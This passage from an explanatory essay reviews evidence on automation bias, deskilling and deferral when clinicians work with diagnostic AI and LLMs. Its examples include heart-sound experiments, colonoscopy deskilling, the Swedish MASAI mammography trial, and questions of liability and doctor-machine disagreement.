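If the missing facts matter so much, deciding who supplies them may be more useful than deciding whether the doctor or the LLM gives an opinion first. These experiments all tested physicians, so they don't show how much anyone else's information would add. *Human-AI teaming*, an observational study of simulated hospital teams with an AI agent, found that teams that performed better interacted differently from those that performed worse, but it can't show whether the interaction caused the difference in performance.

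The kinds of fact each person can supply are fairly clear. A nurse can report whether the pain began before or after the last dose, and whether a patient who seemed well on the morning round was confused at three o'clock. A pharmacist can see that a patient collected only two of the last six monthly supplies of a tablet, which may explain why it seems not to be working. The patient knows when the trouble started and which treatments they would refuse.

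The order also matters for nurses and patients. If a nurse sees "probable heart failure" on the screen before she describes the patient's breathing, she may look for signs of heart failure and record little else. She should write down her observations before she sees anyone's list of possible diagnoses. Patients should likewise have a chance to tell their story before anyone asks them the program's specific questions.

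The record also needs to keep observations separate from opinions. Hospital notes usually contain a working diagnosis, often copied from one entry to the next, which can sway an LLM just as a referral letter can. GPT-4 followed clinicians' answers closely in Everett and colleagues' trial, so the software should produce its first list from the observations alone. It can then read the earlier opinions and report whether they change anything. This separation won't be perfect, because a doctor's choice of tests can reveal what she suspects. For example, she will order different tests for suspected heart failure than for suspected pneumonia.

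When a case justifies the effort, the nurse, the pharmacist and the patient would supply their facts first. The LLM would then store its list of possible diagnoses while the doctor writes her own short list, and the software would show both lists together. The synthesis should give the fact each disagreement depends on and the person who can check it, rather than a verdict on who is right. In the made-up chest pain case, the doctor and the LLM disagree about pericarditis, and the nurse can ask the patient to lean forward to see whether that eases the pain.

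## Preventing overreliance and loss of skill

Leaving the final decision to a doctor protects patients from bad advice only if the doctor rejects it. Doctors who know enough to see that the advice is wrong may still follow it because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when the evidence at hand contradicts it. They may also have relied on good advice for so long that they can no longer recognize bad advice. This is an example of deskilling, the loss of an ability through leaving the task to a machine. A hospital can look for automation bias in recent decisions, but it may not discover deskilling until the machine fails.

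### Trusting the label over the patients

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians a wrong AI classification and the evidence to recognise that it was wrong. They recruited 223 physicians online for two experiments and asked them to imagine treating an invented disease with an unproven drug. Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

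The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Right answer |
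|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Useful drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' own choices made the labels look right. With the useful drug, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients would recover in the first group and 14 in the second. A physician who only remembered who got better would conclude that the AI had been right, although the five extra recoveries came entirely from giving more people the drug. She had to compare treated patients across the two groups to find the mistake. She also needed untreated patients to measure the drug's effect in the "highly sensitive" group, and she had left only about three of them untreated.

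In the first experiment, physicians who thought the AI was more reliable didn't follow its labels significantly more than the others did. A hospital therefore can't assume that physicians who doubt the AI are safe from overreliance.

The physicians' behaviour wasn't obviously unreasonable. They knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental or well tested, so some deference made sense at the start. This justifies their first few prescriptions better than their ratings after 60 patients. The experiments also don't show that the physicians trusted the label because it came from an AI, since internet volunteers in an earlier version made the same mistake with labels not described as AI-based. In practice, doctors know much more about their patients than a label and an outcome.

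### A machine that stopped working

In those experiments, the machine was wrong from the start. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied an AI that deteriorated. They asked 48 participants to use its advice in classifying 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

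The participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had set its answers in advance. The answers were correct for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Each of the last ten sounds was also shown with a picture from a different recording, which should have been a further clue that something was wrong.

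Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the opposite of the AI's advice was always correct, so participants rejected a little over half of its answers and agreed with the rest. Half of the participants classified each sound before seeing the advice, and the accuracy of these first answers didn't decline significantly across the four blocks. Once the AI had deteriorated, participants did worse with it than without it, although they would have made some of the errors anyway.

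In the first block, the machine was right 90% of the time, but the participants scored 81% because they overrode it too often. When the machine was broken, they didn't override it often enough.

Afterwards, only six people (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5% said they had noticed. This is not very surprising, because a doctor who isn't told the correct answers can observe only how often she and the AI disagree. Suppose she is right about 80% of heart sounds and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. They will disagree on three of the first ten sounds, then four, then five, and then eight. She won't notice the increase from three to four, and even when they disagree on eight, she can't tell which of them is wrong.

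Many participants seem to have doubted their own judgement rather than the AI's. Among those who gave their own answer first, confidence in that answer fell although accuracy didn't, and this confidence fell sooner than trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively attribute this self-doubt to the advertised 96%.

The setting was artificial, since the AI broke down within 40 cases, always in the same order, and the participants couldn't examine a patient. A real fault might develop more slowly and be harder to notice, or it might produce an absurd answer that any doctor would catch.

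### How often wrong advice wins

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025. In the trial, 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of them got the original recommendations, and the other half got a version in which the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six cases. Physicians with the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed version scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

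Only half the cases contained errors, so the average understates the effect of a wrong recommendation. If all the damage occurred in those three cases, the physicians lost about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did may have been even larger.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes by itself. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used a model's natural errors in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians answered 736 skin-disease questions, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

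In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the LLM was wrong. The physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of these. One could report this as automation bias in 2% of all decisions or in 35% of those where it could have occurred. The 35% measures how well the physicians resist bad advice. The 2% is closer to what patients would experience, but it would grow if the LLM became less reliable, even if the physicians behaved as before.

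Published rates of automation bias are therefore hard to compare. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong AI one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, but that total includes cases where the AI was right. They switched from a wrong judgement to a right one 29 times, so switching did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more common, but it seems to have made the resulting estimates less accurate.

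If an AI is accurate enough, doctors can make more mistakes by rejecting its advice than by accepting it. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* describes clinicians who disagreed with an AI about 499 of 1,300 images. They accepted the AI's diagnosis for 395 of these images and were wrong about 16. They rejected it for the other 104 and were wrong about 71. Warning these clinicians to be more sceptical of the AI might have made their diagnoses less accurate.

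Wrong advice also causes harm outside experiments. *Black Box Warning*, a review of LLMs in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation. Doctors accepted about a quarter of the wrong readings, and about one in ten led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting.

### Making the clinician answer first

Researchers often propose cognitive forcing as a remedy, for example by having clinicians answer before they see the system's advice. This didn't help in the heart-sound experiment, where participants who had answered first scored 52% in the last block and those who saw the advice first scored 65%. The difference is weak evidence that answering first does harm, since each group had only 24 people and the researchers had predicted the opposite, but it gives little sign of a benefit. In the dermatology study,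 every physician had also committed to an answer first, and physicians still abandoned correct answers.

Other studies are more favourable. Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than showing people an explanation did. The participants were members of the public choosing healthier ingredients for meals, and they tended to dislike the designs that worked best. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians deferred noticeably more to an LLM when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement.

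The conflict may arise because a first answer protects a doctor from overreliance only if she can give reasons for it. A doctor who has written "pneumonia, because of the fever and the crackles on the left" can weigh those findings against a system's suggestion of heart failure. A participant who thought a heart sound was probably normal could only play it again. Nobody has tested this explanation properly, but it suggests asking clinicians for a reason along with their answer, at least when a mistake would be serious.

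The answer a doctor gives before seeing the system's advice is worth recording, even if doing so doesn't prevent overreliance or loss of skill. Without it, the hospital can't tell whether the doctor already agreed with the system or gave up their own answer to follow it. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends using such records to examine cases where doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one, as well as cases where they corrected a mistake.

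### Showing how sure the machine is

A system that is right 90% of the time would be much safer if it flagged the 10% of answers likely to be wrong. For a displayed confidence to be useful, about 60% of the answers marked "60% sure" should be right, and about 95% of those marked "95% sure". An overall accuracy figure doesn't show which answers are doubtful. Participants in the heart-sound experiment knew the AI's overall accuracy, but that figure was badly out of date by the second block.

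*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the best test so far of a way to reduce overreliance. The researchers gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, and planted errors in the recommendations for three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a green, yellow or red light. The rating was an average from three LLMs made by different developers. The physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

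The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the lights and how much from the general accuracy figure. It may also overstate how well the method works, because people had inserted the errors, and three independent LLMs have a good chance of noticing those. LLMs' natural mistakes overlap more, as Zöller and colleagues found when they pooled diagnoses from several models, and the light will be green if all four models share a misconception.

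The dermatology study shows how sources that seem to support a wrong answer can mislead physicians. The physicians judged whether the sources under each of the LLM's answers supported it, which gave them a rough indication of whether the answer was right. The LLM was right on about 93% of questions when at least one source seemed to support its answer and about 66% when none did, so the physicians had good reason to pay attention to the sources. When the LLM was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions if no source seemed to support the LLM's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

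With a confidence signal, doctors catch more of the errors the system marks as low-confidence but fewer of those it marks as high-confidence. The signal is worthwhile if high-confidence errors are rare and no worse than the others, which a hospital has to check with its own cases before installing it.

### Training and planted errors

Both groups in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate an LLM's output critically. The training didn't fully prevent overreliance, but the trial doesn't show how much it helped because there was no untrained group.

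Experience seems to reduce overreliance somewhat. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists saw ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the rating was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%, still far below the 82% the most experienced achieved when the rating was right. In the ear study, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of disagreements and junior residents accepted it in 80%.

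Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarizes a commentary that lists four things clinicians need to oversee a machine: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene. Training, such as lectures about automation bias, supplies only the knowledge. A resident who has six minutes per patient and works under a consultant who dislikes arguments still lacks at least the time and the authority.

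A more demanding kind of training is to mix wrong answers into clinicians' work and tell them afterwards which ones they missed. Airport security similarly projects pictures of weapons onto baggage scanner screens. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) proposes planting known errors, measuring how often reviewers catch them, and setting thresholds at which the machine must defer. This is his opinion about oversight in general, not a tested method for hospitals, but it would supply the feedback that the heart-sound participants lacked.

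Planted errors must never reach a patient, so they belong in practice cases or old records, not in live orders. The test set should also contain plenty of correct advice. Otherwise, clinicians can get a perfect score by rejecting everything, which would teach them to distrust a good system. A small test gives only a rough measure of an individual's skill. If a doctor catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Pooling the results of thirty doctors gives a much more precise estimate of the department's overall rate.

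### Warnings outside the machine's range

Some errors are predictable from the input, and a computer is much better suited to catching them than a tired doctor. According to the instructions in the heart-sound experiment, the AI had learned from recordings of people aged 0 to 21. A real product trained on the same age range might do badly on a 75-year-old with a stiff heart valve, but one line of code could make it check the patient's age and decline to answer. In the last block of the experiment, software could also have compared the sound with the picture and reported that they didn't match.

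An AI's accuracy also depends on the quality of its input. The thyroid review describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and its advice did not improve the operators' biopsy decisions. The review recommends that such systems check the quality of each scan and abstain when they can't support an answer. Abstaining is safer than giving a wrong answer marked as low-confidence, because the doctor has no answer to copy.

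But these checks only catch the kinds of unusual case that someone anticipated. A program can verify that a patient is 15 and the recording is clear, yet have no record that he is a professional athlete. If warnings appear for every slightly unusual patient, doctors will also dismiss them, as they do thousands of drug interaction alerts.

Someone above the level of the individual doctor needs to check for gradual deterioration in the machine's or the doctors' performance. A doctor can't notice that she now disagrees with the machine in four cases out of ten instead of three, but a hospital with 1,000 cases a month would see disagreements rise from about 260 to 440. Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals and developers are better placed than clinicians to detect such shifts. The count wouldn't show whether the machine or the doctors had got worse, but it would give the hospital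 a reason to investigate.

### Bainbridge's ironies and Air France 447

Every remedy described so far depends on a clinician who can recognize a wrong answer when she looks closely. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew on industrial plants and aircraft to explain why automation tends to erode that ability. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

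People are bad at watching something that hardly ever goes wrong, and their attention fades within about half an hour. They are even worse at taking over, because skills decline without practice and an operator who hasn't been controlling the process has no clear picture of its current state. She has to take over when conditions are abnormal, so she needs to be more skilled than the operators of the past. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

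She also noticed that the problem is hard to see in the first generation of supervisors. They supervise well because they used to do the job by hand, and their successors won't have learned what that work taught them. A hospital that tests its AI with doctors who trained before the AI existed may get a result that it can't reproduce fifteen years later.

The LessWrong commenter who feared that doctors would forget how to diagnose was thinking of Air France flight 447. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus over the Atlantic for about a minute, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The crew never recovered from the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea within five minutes of the autopilot disconnecting, killing all 228 people on board.

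The accident fits Bainbridge's description closely, but it is weaker evidence of forgetting than the commenter implied. French investigators found that the co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, so this was not a skill they had lost. The distinction matters in medicine because a 55-year-old specialist may lose a skill that a 28-year-old resident may never acquire.

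The comparison also fails in a way that makes medicine look worse. The pilots knew that the autopilot had disconnected, whereas a diagnostic program that goes wrong usually keeps producing answers in the same format. But most doctors have more than five minutes and can call a colleague. As the advocate of the teammate system pointed out, flying might also be no safer without autopilots.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

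The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. Doctors then used the AI for some examinations but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

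| | Examinations | With an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without using it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, using it | 734 | 25.3% |

After being exposed to AI, doctors working without it found adenomas in six fewer patients per 100 than before (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). HMP Global Learning Network reports that exposure to AI was still associated with lower odds of finding an adenoma (odds ratio 0.69) in an analysis that also included the patients' age and sex. The researchers told The Hospitalist that every participating doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

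The study compared detection rates before and after the AI arrived and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without exposure to it, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The detection rate in examinations with AI was also 3 percentage points lower than the rate before the AI arrived. That difference could be chance, but one would expect a useful detection system to raise the rate. Either the AI did little good in these centres, or something unrelated to it was lowering detection in examinations both with and without it.

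The researchers were surprised that rates fell most steeply in the centres that had started with the highest rates. Chance would tend to produce the same pattern, because a centre whose rate was high by luck in the first quarter is likely to have a lower rate in the next.

Even if the AI caused the whole drop, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively without the AI. The researchers described a negative effect on behaviour. A habit of attention may return faster than a lost skill, but a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient in either case.

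Trainees may even benefit from learning with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI did better on quality measures in later examinations than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so a couple of talented trainees could have produced the result. But a system that points out adenomas could plausibly teach trainees what they look like. The effect may depend on whether the system points them out while the trainee is still looking or after she has tried to find them herself.

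The evidence for deskilling is thus suggestive, but it doesn't establish that AI causes a six-point loss. Prospective studies are a better guide because researchers can decide beforehand which doctors and examinations to compare. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is a prospective study of doctors in Norway with different levels of experience.

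### When a lost skill still matters

Losing a skill matters only if someone still needs it. Doctors once tasted urine to detect diabetes, and they no longer need to. Other skills are still needed, but sometimes so rarely that an AI's benefit outweighs their loss. Suppose an AI raises accuracy by 5 percentage points when it is available, and the resulting loss of skill lowers accuracy by 6 points when it isn't. If the AI is unavailable for 2% of patients, accuracy rises by 5 points for 98% of patients and falls by 6 points for the rest, an average gain of almost 4.8 points. The AI would have to be unavailable for about 45% of patients before the loss outweighed the gain.

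Averages are a poor guide to outages, however, because all the affected patients arrive at once. In May 2021, a ransomware attack forced Ireland's health service to shut down its computer systems nationwide, and the disruption lasted for weeks. To prepare for such an event, a hospital needs enough people on each shift who can handle emergencies without these systems, but not every doctor has to keep every skill.

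Unusual patients create a steadier need for unaided diagnosis. When the system correctly abstains because its knowledge doesn't cover such a patient, the case goes to a doctor who may not have diagnosed anything unaided for months. These cases will also tend to be difficult, since the system handles the easy ones. Hospitals could send them all to a few specialists who keep practicing unaided diagnosis, much as they already do with rare diseases, but someone would still have to recognize an unusual case when the system fails to flag it.

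The need to supervise the machine is the strongest reason to preserve a clinician's skill, because it applies to every patient. In the earlier example, a clinician raised a machine's score from 900 to 915 cases in 1,000 by correcting 60 errors while overturning 45 correct answers. If she loses some of her skill and corrects only 40 errors, the score drops to 895, which is worse than the machine alone, yet an observer would notice no change in how she works. The hospital then has to restore her skill or stop counting her as a safeguard. Keeping her in the process without doing either is the worst choice, because everyone will assume that somebody is checking the machine's answers.

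### Keeping in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was too risky. Practice is easier to arrange in medicine, because the AI's advice can come after the clinician's own judgment. A radiologist can read one scan in ten before the AI's marks appear, then look at them before she signs the report. She gets practice and immediate feedback, and the AI still checks the patient's scan. Cognitive forcing may therefore be more valuable for preserving skill than for preventing today's errors. Schlicker and colleagues also think it may preserve diagnostic skill, though it takes extra time, but their experiment didn't measure whether skill was preserved.

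Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026), in *Chest auscultation*, recommend something similar for stethoscopes that classify heart and lung sounds. The doctor listens, forms an impression and then compares it with the machine's classification, which may sharpen her listening skills instead of replacing them. This works best if the machine is usually right. A doctor who trains with a faulty one will learn its mistakes, as the physicians did with the meaningless labels, so some practice cases should have answers known from another source, such as an ultrasound scan of the heart.

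The first answers from these sessions also show whether a skill is fading. If a department's doctors find 28 adenomas per 100 patients unaided one year and 22 the next, it has a problem worth investigating, whatever the cause. But detecting such a decline takes many cases. The Polish study included about 1,400 examinations, and the true fall could still have been anywhere between 2 and 10 points, so a single doctor cannot measure her own decline by counting for a few months.

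## Deciding which decisions need a clinician

Keeping clinicians skilled enough to check a machine takes time and money, so a hospital should also ask which of the machine's answers need checking. Laboratories don't have a doctor recount the cells after every automated blood count. But few patients would want software alone to decide whether they should have a risky operation. Most decisions fall in between, and requiring a clinician's approval for all of them can leave patients worse off.

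### The case against a clinician in every decision

Suppose software makes the right decision on 980 of 1,000 prescription renewals. A doctor then spends two minutes reviewing each one. She corrects 12 of the 20 mistakes but overturns 20 correct decisions. The hospital pays for 33 hours of her time, and the number of wrong decisions rises from 20 to 28. Some patients may also run out of tablets while they wait for her review.

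The 33 hours were still worthwhile if the 12 mistakes the doctor caught were overdoses and her 20 wrong reversals only led to a phone call. But anyone who wants a doctor to approve every decision has to argue that the mistakes she catches are that much worse than the ones she adds, which gets harder as the machine improves.

In several trials, GPT-4 alone did at least as well as doctors who used it, and newer models have widened the gap. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 series, LLMs from 2024 that work through a problem before answering. They released the study as a preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, and published it at the end of April 2026. According to TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical*, the models outperformed physicians on six kinds of reasoning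 task.

In one task, an o1 model had a median score of 89% on the treatment cases from Goh and colleagues' trial, about twice what doctors had scored with GPT-4. As in that trial, the scoring favoured long lists. Another task used the records of fewer than 80 real emergency patients. At triage, when staff knew least about the patients, o1 named the right diagnosis or something very close for about two thirds of them. Two experienced physicians working from the same records each did so for roughly half.

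The emergency result is more impressive because nobody had tidied up the records for a test. Still, a nurse had already examined each patient and chosen what to write down, and the model's answers didn't affect anyone's care. Buckley told TechTarget that AI is still very far from reproducing all of a physician's reasoning, partly because it can't examine patients. He wants clinical trials next.

In *Beyond Assistance* (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar, a computer scientist at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, conclude from results like these that if doctors add little when they check the AI's work, the two should have separate roles. They describe three ways to divide the work in radiology. The AI could gather the patient's history before a radiologist reads the scan. The radiologist could read the scan first and leave the report to the AI. Or the AI could handle the clear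 cases alone and send the rest to a radiologist.

The study of 227 radiologists who gave an AI's results too little weight led to a similar recommendation, to give most cases either to the AI or to a radiologist and rarely to both. Rajpurkar was one of its researchers, so this isn't independent support.

Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, gave TechTarget an uncontroversial example of clinicians and machines having separate roles. As a medical student, he spent 30 to 60 minutes per test counting blood cells under a microscope. A machine now counts them more accurately, and doctors use the result. Shah calls this true human-machine collaboration, although the human no longer does any of the counting.

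### Splitting cases instead of sharing them

Most diagnoses are less uniform than blood counts, so the machine needs a way to recognize cases it should leave to someone else. Passing them on is called deferral. The machine should defer a case when:

(clinician's chance of being right − machine's chance of being right) × harm of a mistake > cost of the clinician's time

Both probabilities are for the individual case, not the average case. Suppose the machine's confidence is high in 800 of 1,000 cases and low in the other 200.

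| | Cases | Machine right | Clinician right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine sure | 800 | 776 (97%) | 720 (90%) |
| Machine unsure | 200 | 130 (65%) | 150 (75%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 906 | 870 |

If the machine decides its high-confidence cases and defers the rest to the clinician, together they get 776 + 150 = 926 right. This is strong complementarity, and the clinician sees only a fifth of the cases. She prevents one mistake for every ten cases she handles, so deferral is worthwhile if preventing a mistake is worth more than ten consultations. If she also decided the other 800 cases alone, there would be 56 more mistakes.

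The gain depends on the machine being less confident in the cases it is more likely to get wrong. If it deferred 200 of the 1,000 cases at random, the clinician would get 174 right and the machine would get about 725 of the remaining 800. The total of 899 is worse than the 906 the machine would get alone. A hospital also has to measure how well its clinicians do on the deferred cases. If it compared only overall accuracy, 87% for the clinicians and 90.6% for the machine, it could wrongly conclude that the clinicians have nothing to add.

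Even when deferral works, 24 of the machine's 800 high-confidence answers are wrong, and no clinician sees them. Deferring more cases to the clinician wouldn't necessarily help, because on these 800 cases the clinician is wrong more than three times as often as the machine. If one of those errors could be a missed heart attack, another test is usually the better precaution, because it gives whoever decides new information.

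### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest trial of a similar arrangement is MASAI, in which AI helped with breast screening for more than 50,000 Swedish women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms into those that needed one reader and those that needed two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group, so the published rates can be converted into approximate numbers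 of women.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening (calculated) | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers (calculated) | about 82 | about 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' screen-reading workload also fell by 44%, from about two readings per woman to about 1.1, according to an earlier analysis reported in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

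Some reports overstated the trial's findings. ecancer wrote that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12%. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers were testing whether the AI group's rate was at most 20% higher, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly met that criterion.

The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have come to light within two years without AI, unless the AI group happened to have more cancer to begin with. Some would have turned up at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have caused trouble, in which case those women had treatment they didn't need. The trial hasn't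 followed the women long enough to distinguish these cases.

Even on a cautious interpretation, radiologists in the trial did a little over half the usual work, and patients were no worse off on the measures reported so far. This is good evidence against requiring a second radiologist for every mammogram, but it doesn't support removing the first, because a radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial.

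### What a clinician can add

Physicians' groups argue that clinicians are needed for more than accuracy. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as getting the answer.

Context includes facts that are never recorded. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who comes in for a prescription renewal and mentions a headache or a rash. The clinician has to work out whether the medicine is causing it. David Liebovitz of Northwestern Medicine told TechTarget that AI still can't pick up tone of voice or body language.

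This is a good reason to involve a clinician when a patient has a new symptom, but a weaker reason to involve one in every renewal. Software can ask about headaches and rashes, and refer anyone who says yes to a clinician. In many renewals today, a clinician approves the request without talking to the patient, so software should be compared with that clinician rather than with an attentive doctor who has twenty minutes for each patient. Software will still miss the patient who says she is fine but whose voice suggests otherwise.

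Judgement matters most when the right answer depends on what the patient wants. Two people with the same scan and prognosis can reasonably choose different treatments, and no accuracy figure can show that one of them chose wrongly. An LLM could also ask about their aims, but patients often work out what they want while talking about it, and some will tell a long-time doctor things they wouldn't type into an app.

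Deferral covers some of the unusual cases, those the machine can detect as unusual. It won't detect a case that is unusual because of something nobody has recorded, like the profession of the athlete with the slow pulse. A clinician has a chance of spotting such a case only if they also meet patients for reasons other than deferral.

### Who takes the blame

A doctor who signs off on a decision can lose her licence or face a lawsuit if she was careless. This gives her a reason to be careful and the patient someone who has to explain what happened. Both benefits are small if she had no real chance to get the decision right.

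Zhu and colleagues cite a warning by Hussain and colleagues that clinicians can become "liability sinks", responsible for AI errors they can neither understand nor prevent. Suppose a clinic gives a doctor two hours to approve 240 prescription renewals. She has 30 seconds for each, which isn't enough time to open the patient's record. If one of the renewals causes a serious bleed, the clinic can blame her because she signed it, although her approval did nothing to make the patient safer.

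Acne prescriptions in Utah are an even clearer example. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that an app made by Nolla Health can now write them, and that each carries a clinician's name even though no person writes it. A patient who reads the label could easily think the clinician had considered her case.

Each party should be responsible for what it controls. The developer can best answer for how the software behaves, and the hospital for its choice of software and how much time it gives staff to check the software's output. A doctor should answer for the decisions she could examine and change. If a hospital can't give her the time to do that, it should say openly that the software decides, and accept responsibility for those decisions.

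### When doctor and machine disagree

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, discuss three ways a doctor can settle a disagreement with the machine: defer to it, overrule it, or ask another doctor for a second opinion. They think each is sometimes right, but none works as a general rule.

They imagine a 75-year-old who arrives at an emergency department short of breath. A scan shows a small blood clot in the lung. Such clots can be fatal, and the usual treatment is an anticoagulant, but this patient has had bleeding in the gut and has chronic kidney disease. A fictional program called PE-TER recommends the full dose. Dr. Parker would rather give no treatment and watch the patient closely. The patient is stable and fears anticoagulants after a bad experience with them. Studies of small clots conflict, and the guidelines allow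 either choice.

Deferring to PE-TER makes sense if it has more relevant information than the clinician. In the example, its recommendations are about as good as a clinician's, and it can compare the patient with many similar ones. But Dr. Parker has heard about the patient's earlier treatment and fear. Pozzi and colleagues point out that both could be partly right, or both wrong. They also think disagreement can be useful in itself and needn't always end with one deferring to the other.

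When a doctor's conclusion differs from a program's, the way to resolve it depends on where they differ. If they differ on whether the scan shows a clot, one of them is wrong, and a radiologist can look again. If they differ on the risk of bleeding, the doctor can check which facts the program used and add any that were missing. But both may estimate that treatment would lower the chance of another clot from 4% to 1% and raise the chance of a serious bleed from 2% to 5%, and still differ on whether to treat. The patient then has to decide which danger is worse, because there is no factual dispute left for a more accurate program or a second doctor to resolve.

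This also partly answers whether to tell patients about the disagreement, a question Pozzi and Jongsma leave open in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*. When the disagreement depends on the patient's preferences, the doctor can't settle it without telling them.

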